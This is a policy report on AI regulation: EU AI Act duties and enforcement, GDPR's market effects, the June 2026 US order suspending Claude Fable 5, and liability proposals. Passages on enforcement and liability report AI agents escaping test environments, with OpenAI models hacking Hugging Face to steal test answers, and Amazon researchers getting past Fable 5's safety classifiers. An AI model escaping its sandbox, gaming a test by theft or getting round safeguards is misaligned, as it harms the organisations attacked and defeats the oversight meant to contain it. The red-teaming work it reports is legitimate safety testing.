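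A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should be spared the extra duties because it is less capable than the best models. The Commission can also impose those duties on a very capable model that used less computing power than the threshold. The American state laws would not cover such a model.

The table compares the thresholds with the cost of computing, assuming a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. It leaves out staff and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run.

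| Training computation | Computing cost | EU duties above this level | California and New York duties above this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | $140,000 | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | None |
| 10^25 operations | $14 million | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None |
| 10^26 operations | $140 million | The same | Basic duties, or the full set for companies with over $500 million in revenue |

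The EU's rules therefore reach much smaller developers. Because the duties don't depend on revenue, a start-up that trains a large enough model has all of them before it has sold anything.

Most start-ups adapt other companies' models, though, and the Commission treats them leniently. A company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then it has to document only its own changes. According to the Act's preamble, small firms should also have simpler ways to comply.

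Developers who publish a model under a free licence also have fewer obligations. Article 53 of the Act exempts them from the technical documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary. Models with systemic risk don't qualify. The licence must also let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment, so Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, which limit resale, probably wouldn't qualify either.

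### The code of practice and the fines

The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in it, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security measures apply only to developers of models above the 10^25 threshold. Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. Companies that don't sign must persuade the Commission by other means.

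The signatories listed on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with small European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. So small companies can manage the code, at least where the safety part doesn't apply. xAI signed only the safety part. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

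Since August, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers if those aren't enough.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. A fine of 3% of that would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The actual limit would probably be lower, because Article 101 uses the previous financial year's turnover and Anthropic has been growing fast.

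In the earlier example, two more weeks of promised tests cost Anthropic about $26 million. If skipping them risked a $2 billion fine, running them would be cheaper whenever the chance of that fine exceeded 1.3%.

The €15 million figure is harsher on small developers because it is more than 3% of turnover for any company with turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €10 million could in theory be fined one and a half times that amount. Such a fine is unlikely because Article 101 requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate, but a cautious investor may still ask about the risk.

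### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these powers concerns harm done before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

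By early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to some developers, whom it didn't name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) adds that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found insufficient. The office wanted to know about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

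Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. The Commission itself said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

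The AI Office may struggle to do this work quickly. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes two exemptions. One covers models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing "in real world conditions". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes pre-market research models. Some lawyers conclude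 that the Commission has no power over the summer's breaches.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave the press the opposite view. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

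This makes sense as policy, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the model is on sale, but it fits the Act's text badly. A developer puts a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and nobody supplied the escaped agent. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help either, since the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data.

The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of companies that already sell frontier models. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks over the model's whole life, including during development before sale. If OpenAI or Anthropic later sold the model that escaped, or had already sold it, the Commission could argue that the company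 failed to assess the danger properly. Bloomberg's sources describe the possible case in similar terms.

Pistillo also reads the Act as covering a model that employees use for everyday work, even if the company never sells it, but not one that the company is still testing before internal use or uses only for scientific research. Whether the Act applies may therefore depend on what each agent was doing when it escaped. The EU's Court of Justice will make the final decision, because the Commission's guidelines aren't binding.

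*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish a model alongside a scientific paper may be liable under the Act. The Act could therefore impose legal duties on a student who uploads a model to Hugging Face but none on a company whose test agent breaks into the site.

### Models that reached Europe late

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in Europe. Most of the best-known cases involved laws other than the AI Act, although commentators often blame the Act.

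| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unavailable for four weeks | Privacy law |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Arrived almost four months after the US and British launch | Privacy law |
| Meta AI, 2024–25 | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy law |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024–25 | Arrived five months after the US launch | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
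| Meta's Llama models that handle images, from 2024 | Licence excludes people and companies based in the EU | Disputed |
| OpenAI's first Sora, 2024–25 | Arrived almost three months after the US launch | Unclear |

The Llama case gives the strongest grounds for blaming the Act. Meta cited an unpredictable regulatory environment in Europe, which could include the Act. But press reports at the time said the problem was privacy law and Meta's wish to train on European users' posts. Sora also came late to Britain, where the Act doesn't apply, so the Act can't fully explain that delay.

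The timing supports the same conclusion. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all of these delays had started, so the Act could have contributed only if companies were anticipating it. Claude Mythos Preview reached few Europeans in 2026 because Anthropic restricted it everywhere. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that European regulators were still trying to get access in May.

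Some of these delays improved the product. Before returning to Italy, OpenAI explained its use of personal data more clearly, gave users a way to object to training on their data and added an age check. A late launch does much less to limit harm that crosses borders. People in Paris had to wait for Sora, but a fake video made with it in Texas could reach them the day it launched there.

### What the privacy law did to competition

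The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires organisations to have a legal reason, such as consent, for handling personal data. It applies to firms of almost any size. Its maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and other services before and after the EU's privacy law took effect. One week afterwards, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU.

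Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Concentration is usually measured by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares, so a 17% rise is like three firms going from shares of 50%, 30% and 20% to 60%, 25% and 15%. Suppliers that used personal data accounted for most of the increase, and the companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

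By the end of 2018, the overall changes in supplier use and concentration had disappeared. They lasted only in advertising, the category regulators were watching most closely, which suggests that the effect depended on how seriously websites took the threat of enforcement. This is mild evidence that one law need not permanently close a market, but the result might have been different if regulators had enforced it strictly everywhere.

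The losses look larger among apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, it estimated that in the long run the law would reduce both people's use of apps and the benefit they get from them by about a third.

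The exits may matter less than the missing new apps, since many abandoned apps have few users. Nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular, so half as many attempts probably means fewer successes. The study doesn't show whether the law was worth it, because it doesn't put a value on the privacy users gained. The evidence that the law caused the fall relies heavily on timing, and Google was tightening its own rules for apps in 2018, which could explain some of the exits.

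Other studies give a more mixed picture:

- Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites and also found rising concentration, with Google losing less than other suppliers. Websites that the law didn't cover cut back too, so comparing European sites with others may understate the effect.
- Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider. European firms stored 26% less data than similar American firms and did 15% less processing, as if data had become 20% more expensive. That is a substantial cost, but far from a closed market.
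- Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, in *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?*, found little sign that European news and media sites published less.

### Why fixed costs keep small firms out

Suppose a small company can build an app for €300,000, with a one-in-ten chance of earning €4 million. It would earn €400,000 on average, so it goes ahead. If a new law requires €150,000 of legal and technical work before launch, the company would lose €50,000 on average, so it doesn't build the app. A large firm with the same idea already has lawyers and procedures, so the law might cost it only €10,000, and it still launches the app.

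If the law applied only to apps that had succeeded, the small company would pay the €150,000 one time in ten, or €15,000 on average. It would still expect to gain €85,000, so it would go ahead. The GDPR is closer to the first version, because an app has to comply from its first user. The revenue threshold in the American state laws works like the second.

The EU's computation thresholds fall in between, since they exempt small models but not large models that fail. If the duties above 10^25 operations cost a developer $2 million per model, they add 14% to the $14 million computing bill at the threshold but only 1.4% to the bill at 10^26 operations. Similarly, if the paperwork for a model just above 10^23 operations costs $30,000, it adds more than a fifth to the computing bill, unless the developer publishes the model under a free licence.

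Most estimates of the Act's cost cover a different part of it, the rules for "high-risk" systems that companies use for sensitive purposes such as hiring. A 2021 study for the Commission, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, estimated the cost at about €29,000 a year for a system worth €170,000, or 17%. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it.

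The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used that study in 2021 to calculate that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The CEPS researchers replied that this misread their work. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that did not already take such precautions.

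Neither estimate is much use to a frontier developer, because testing a model for dangerous abilities differs from documenting hiring software. But a developer that can spend $140 million on a single training run could easily afford costs several times as high.

### How far the comparison carries over

The cost of computing power keeps far more firms out of the market for frontier models than paperwork does. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that training is so expensive, and running a finished model so cheap, that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

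A year later the same economists, Korinek and Vipra (2024), described fierce competition in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4 and noted that xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. High fixed costs evidently didn't deter companies with enough money. Compliance costs that are a small fraction of the computing bill probably won't either, although they could make a company launch elsewhere first.

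The other effect that Johnson and colleagues found, customers choosing suppliers that seem safe, may apply better to the AI Act. A bank nervous about the Act may pick a developer it has heard of over an equally good newcomer, even if both comply. The code of practice could reduce this problem, because a small developer can sign it and point to the same list as Google. But it won't help if customers assume only a large company can afford to keep its promises.

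The thousands of small companies that build products on top of these models are much more like the app makers of 2018. They have little money, and most of them will fail. The duties for model developers barely apply to them, but for those in sensitive fields such as hiring, the high-risk rules could cost more than building the first version of the product. In July the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but, according to the law firm WSGR, left the rules for models in place. The postponement gives these small companies time to grow before they have to comply, but it also means that nobody can yet measure whether the rules will drive them out of the market.

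## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export powers against Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. This in effect took the model off the market, something the European Commission has not yet done to any frontier model. Two weeks later, the US government asked OpenAI to offer its next model only to customers that officials had approved. It took both steps without published rules. Economists have made a careful argument for requiring permission before a release, but what they describe is quite different from what happened in June.

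### Release, recall and return

Until June, developers chose whether to let the government test their models. Anthropic had taken part in these tests for nearly two years, and in May the federal testing centre CAISI agreed with developers on voluntary tests before release. On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order, which asks for up to 30 days' access to new models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's briefing, reports that Trump had refused on 21 May to sign a draft with a 90-day period, and that some in the industry wanted 14 days. Officials had until 1 August to design the details, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), noted that the order states that it creates no power to require licences.

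Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

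Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for its own customers, found a way past the classifiers. Its researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June.

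Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence, "until further notice", before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

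On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters story, reports the conditions in a second letter from Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

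OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos 5 came back. At the government's request, it limited the model to about 20 vetted partners (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). Officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, well within the 30 days in Trump's order (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*).

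In theory, OpenAI could have refused. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* explains that when the White House made a request to Anthropic, the government had no specific power to block a release, and its leverage was the threat of a worse relationship.

### The government's reasons

In the first letter, Lutnick cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters described a concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could misuse advanced models. The legal basis was probably the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department often uses that law to send a chip maker a private letter saying it needs a licence to supply a particular customer.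 The department had never used such a letter to cover every foreigner in the world.

Officials had a reasonable case for acting fast. They had heard that the safeguards on a very capable hacking model had a flaw, and they may not have known how serious it was. Anthropic could turn the model back on later, but nobody could have undone a serious attack that happened in the meantime. Quasi-option value, the benefit of keeping options open while learning more, could have justified a short pause while experts examined the flaw.

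The hole seems to have been small, though. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside security experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, who organised their open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, told Hendrix that Amazon had got past a protection that GPT-5.5 doesn't have. A model that writes code also has to find flaws to check its own work.

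The marginal risk was therefore probably close to zero. The main safety gain was the new classifier, which Anthropic could probably have trained while Fable stayed on sale. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

People also suspected other motives. Stamos's charitable reading was that officials had overreacted to something they didn't fully understand. His less charitable one was that they wanted an excuse to punish a company out of political favour. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A week after the shutdown, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* left open whether the reason was security, dislike of Anthropic or both. The Economist editorial that Mint republished said the restriction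 on OpenAI made a grudge look less likely, and suggested that the administration had used the only tool it had.

The order may also discourage testing. Stamos thought Amazon's work was a normal check for a company hosting someone else's model. If a routine report can shut down a product the tester also sells, the tester has a reason to write fewer or vaguer reports.

### What the delay cost

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. If a new model leads its rivals for 120 days, that is about 16% of the lead. The 120-day figure fits GPT-5, which OpenAI replaced after about four months. Epoch AI estimates that this was too short for GPT-5 to earn back what OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before its launch. If the lead lasts only 41 days, Tunguz's figure for the average time a model stays on top, 19 days is about 46% of it.

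| Delay | Days | Share of a 120-day lead | Share of a 41-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 limited to partners | 13 | 11% | 32% |
| Review that some in the industry wanted | 14 | 12% | 34% |
| Fable 5 offline | 19 | 16% | 46% |
| Review in Trump's order | up to 30 | up to 25% | up to 73% |
| Review in the draft he rejected | 90 | 75% | all of it |

The figures in the review rows are upper limits, because a developer can keep testing and improving a model while officials examine it. A developer's lead also shrinks only if its rivals keep advancing. The government also held back OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, so Fable had eight days on general sale before GPT-5.6 joined it.

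Dean Ball, a policy analyst who drafted most of the Trump administration's AI plan, explained why weeks matter so much to developers. Frontier models cost an enormous amount to train, he wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), and companies recover much of this in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins fall. Ball added that companies are building their data centres for customers all over the world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred firms chosen by the government. He had an interest in the matter, since he was joining OpenAI, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports. His point about costs still holds, because training costs the same however long the model sells.

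The loss to society is smaller than the loss to the developer. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026), or $90 million a day. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of that, Anthropic lost about $170 million over the 19 days. But some customers will have used Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and others will have paid a competitor. Money that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI is a transfer, like the owners' loss in Pigou's example of a better production method. Society lost the difference in value between Fable and the next best model for 19 days.

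The order also hurt defenders. Glasswing partners had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those abroad were still waiting when the controls ended. Companies searching their own code lost more than volunteer projects with hundreds of unrepaired flaws, which probably lost little because they had too few people to make repairs.

Investors seem to have treated the episode as temporary. FutureSearch, which forecasts Anthropic's finances, estimated that lifting the controls reversed half to three-quarters of the drop in its pessimistic valuation of the company, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic kept selling its older models throughout, but a new company with a single model would have had nothing left to sell.

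### Why a tax fails when the developer is more optimistic

Guerreiro and colleagues make the best-developed economic case for approval in advance. In their model, each person who uses an AI system slightly harms everyone else, for example by making fraud a little more common. If h is the harm to one household, N the number of households and u the value to the user, society gains from an extra user only if u is greater than (N + 1) × h, because the developer suffers the harm too. The developer sells whenever u is greater than its own estimate of h. It ignores the harm to the N households, and its estimate may also be too low.

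A tax equal to the actual damage deals with the first problem but not the second. Suppose access to a model is worth 10 to each user, and the harm to outsiders is either 2 or 26 per user. The developer thinks the chance of 26 is one in six, so it expects an average harm of 6. Officials, acting for society, think the chance is one in two and expect 14, and nobody knows who is right.

With a tax on actual damage, the developer expects to earn 10 and pay 6, so it still releases the model, although the expected loss to society is 4 per user.

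The tax is weaker still if the developer can't pay it in full. Suppose the developer can never owe more than the 10 it earns from a user. Even a developer who agreed with the officials about the risk would expect an equal chance of paying 2 or 10. The average of 6 is less than it earns, so it would release. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on actual damage fail under this kind of limit even when nobody disagrees about the risk.

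Officials could instead charge the tax in advance, at their own estimate of 14. The developer would then lose 4 on every user and would not release widely. It could still pay for a trial, but the difficulty would arise in the trial instead.

Suppose the chance that a trial reveals the true harm is the square root of the share of the public taking part, so a trial on 25% of people reveals it half of the time. The officials estimate that society loses 4 on each person in the trial. They value knowing the true harm at 4 per head, because they see a one-in-two chance that the harm is 2, in which case a full release gains 8. By their estimate, the best trial covers 25% of the public. The developer also loses 4 on each trial user, but it sees a five-in-six chance that the harm is 2, so it values knowing at 6.67 per head and would run the trial on 69% of the public. By the officials' estimate, society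 would gain about 0.56 per head from that trial, compared with 1 from the 25% trial.

A higher tax of 16.67 per trial user would reduce this developer's testing to 25% of the public. But a developer who shared the officials' doubts would then test on only 9%. No single rate suits both, and officials can't rely on asking developers what they believe, because developers could pay less by pretending to be worried.

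This objection applies to a simple charge per user. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a tax that takes all of a developer's revenue if the developer departs from the trial size officials want. That would work, but it is effectively a licence.

### Test first, then permit or withdraw

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-step approval process that does not require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator approves a model outright if the risk is low enough, and otherwise requires a limited test before deciding.

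Suppose for simplicity that testing the same product on 5% of users always reveals how large the harm is. By the officials' estimate, an immediate release would lose 4 per head while it lasted, so the test would lose 5% of that, or 0.2. Half of the time the test would show that the harm is 2, and the full release would then gain 8, so the test is worth 4 on average. The net gain is 3.8 per head, compared with zero for a ban.

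If the developer's estimate was correct, though, an immediate release would have gained 4 per head, and making 95% of the public wait gave up 3.8 of that for as long as the test lasted. This is a reason to keep tests short even when caution is justified.

Limited trials have precedents. In 2015 Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" where firms test new products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since copied the idea. Some governments have allowed similar trials of driverless cars.

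The argument assumes that the regulator can reverse a release. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a withdrawn system does no harm in the second period. Fable fits this assumption fairly well, since Anthropic switched it off on the evening the letter arrived. But if the product in the example were an open-weight model, the 5% could pass copies to everyone else, and a small test would amount to a full release. Officials would have to refuse it outright, even though it had an even chance of being worth 8 per head.

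Officials can limit harm during a test by choosing trustworthy testers, but such testers reveal less about misuse. The trial users in the paper are ordinary members of the public, who would include a few fraudsters. OpenAI's 20 partners were vetted companies, and watching them work would reveal little about fraud. If xAI had tested Grok's image editor with 20 vetted companies, it would probably not have discovered that users would undress strangers. When testers are vetted, finding such misuse requires tests by experts who try to misuse the model, which the paper also counts as part of the trial. CAISI ran tests of this kind on GPT-5.6.

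GPT-5.6 therefore roughly followed the two-stage scheme, with access for a small group, then government tests, then a decision. Fable went through the stages in the wrong order. Everyone had access until it was withdrawn, and more testing and a limited return for its sister model came only afterward.

A real regulator would also have to deal with several developers at once. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Callander and Li, which found that when firms know more than the regulator about a technology, more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them, so it is less likely to approve good products. A regulator that depends on developers for its evidence may prefer to deal with a few familiar ones.

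### What an approval system would need

Many of the order's critics accept the idea of approval. Anthropic itself said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would need at least four things that the June order lacked:

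1. criteria that developers can read before they finish a model;
2. a deadline for the government's decision;
3. a way to appeal;
4. the same treatment for companies and customers in the same position.

The biggest gap was the lack of known criteria for a licence. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that literally nobody knew the requirements, since even the administration didn't seem to know them. A rule that safeguards must be impossible to bypass would be useless. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent every bypass, and says that such a standard would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

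Anthropic is drafting an alternative with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools. The scheme is sensible, but the companies writing it will also be judged by it, and newcomers had no part in choosing the terms. The government should at least set the passing score.

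A developer can't plan without a deadline. Lutnick's licence requirement ran "until further notice", so Anthropic couldn't know whether that meant three weeks or a year. A law could treat a model as approved if officials raised no objection within 30 days. That would keep an understaffed office from holding up every release, but it could also let a dangerous model through while the staff were busy with another. The office would need enough testers to make the rule safe, and fees from large developers could pay for them.

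To appeal an order, a company needs to see the reasons and findings behind it. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but three days after launch Anthropic had only verbal evidence of the problem and had to guess which report the order was based on. If publishing the details would help attackers, a judge or a technical panel could examine them in private.

Unequal treatment took several forms. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although, according to Stamos, it would do the same work without being tricked. Foreign customers lost access because of their nationality, regardless of what they used the model for. Companies approved to use GPT-5.6 had a better tool than their competitors for 13 days. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) adds that this kind of access should not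 become "the long-term default". Altman's objection has some force even for someone who distrusts OpenAI, because a start-up is less likely than a large company to be on an official's list. Glasswing raised the same problem, except that a private company chose the customers.

It would be fairer for officials to cap the number of users during the test, as Guerreiro and colleagues propose, than to use a list. The developer could fill the places by lottery or in order of application, after the same basic checks for everyone. Small firms could then be among the testers.

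The law would also have to exempt developers that pose little extra risk. Anthropic has promised early government access only for models that "materially advance" what is possible in areas relevant to national security, and it will supply staff and computing power to help the testers. OpenAI could send experts to Washington at short notice. A company with 30 employees could do neither. If approval applied only to models that went well beyond those already on sale, most newcomers would not need it until they had caught up with the leaders. Officials would have to check each developer's claim to be behind the frontier, but that would take much less time than a full review.

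The Economist proposed that elected leaders decide how much risk to accept and that specialist industry bodies under government supervision test the models, as in finance and electric power. It also warned that if a regulator held back several generations of models and then released them together, people would have to adjust to all the changes at once, and the few with early access would already have gained a great deal of power.

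Lifting the controls did not resolve these issues. On 2 July, Fortune (2026) described the United States as still running what was essentially a licensing regime for frontier models. Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Economist advised foreign governments to make sure that their businesses could switch quickly to non-American models running in non-American data centres.

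## Strict liability and insurance

In June 2026, US officials had to decide whether Claude Fable 5 was too dangerous to sell. Under liability law, officials don't have to make that decision, because a developer can release any model but must pay for the harm it causes. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to test a model for longer or drop it, and it can choose the cheapest way to reduce the harm, which an official may not know.

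Holding AI developers liable gained unusual supporters in the autumn of 2026, after several developers admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express, lists among them Nvidia head Jensen Huang, White House adviser David Sacks, and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Supporters disagree about whether the law needs to change, and about whether a developer should pay even if it was careful.

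### When a careful developer still does harm

Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone takes proper precautions.

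Suppose releasing a model is worth 5 to its developer, and the expected harm to outsiders is 10. Tests costing 2 would cut the harm to 4, and no other precaution is worth its cost. Under negligence, the developer runs the tests, owes nothing for the remaining harm and gains 3 by releasing. Society loses 1, because the release is worth 5 and costs 6 in tests and harm. Under strict liability, the developer would also have to pay for the remaining harm, so it would lose 1 by releasing and doesn't release. If the release were worth 7, the developer would go ahead under either rule, but victims would be compensated only under strict liability.

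Negligence liability encourages developers to release models carefully, while strict liability also makes them consider whether to release at all. The second effect matters more when the concern is that models are released too soon.

Strict liability also removes the need to prove carelessness, which can be very hard. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* examines the July breach, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models escaped from the test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. If an employee had done this to cheat on a work exercise, OpenAI would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised the employee well. But the law doesn't treat a model as an employee, and the federal hacking law covers only intentional break-ins.

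Hugging Face would therefore have to show that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI had isolated the test environment and trained its models not to behave like this, and Weil, a law professor, isn't sure that reducing the safeguards was unreasonable. There is no settled standard for careful training, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Weil concludes that developing frontier models should be treated like blasting or keeping wild animals, where those responsible are liable for harm even if they were careful.

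Other lawyers think a negligence claim could succeed in this case. Experts in The Indian Express' story say a court might find a developer careless if it knew its models could hack. OpenAI employees had reportedly raised concerns about the security of its tests. A negligence claim is weaker when a model does something harmful for the first time, because the developer may not have been able to foresee it.

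The main argument against strict liability is that it would slow innovation. Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* in 2025 that software has flourished partly because its makers are so hard to sue, and that vaccines and rocket launches got special protection from lawsuits. But some industries have grown under strict rules. DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted newspaper editorial, points out that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation.

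### The bills and who supports them

The law firm Dickinson Wright noted in November that the United States had no federal law on liability for AI agents (*It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). The table lists the main proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | When the developer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Senators Durbin (Democrat) and Hawley (Republican) | When its product is defective, comes without proper warnings or breaks a promise |
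| Trump America AI Act, a draft from March 2026 | Senator Blackburn (Republican) | For carelessness or a broken warranty, and in some cases regardless of care |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, October 2026 | Senators Hawley and Murphy (Democrat) | When it had reason to know an agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026 | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue |
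| Bills in Rhode Island and New York | State legislators | Regardless of care, if the model's act would be a legal wrong for a person and no user or intermediary was at fault |

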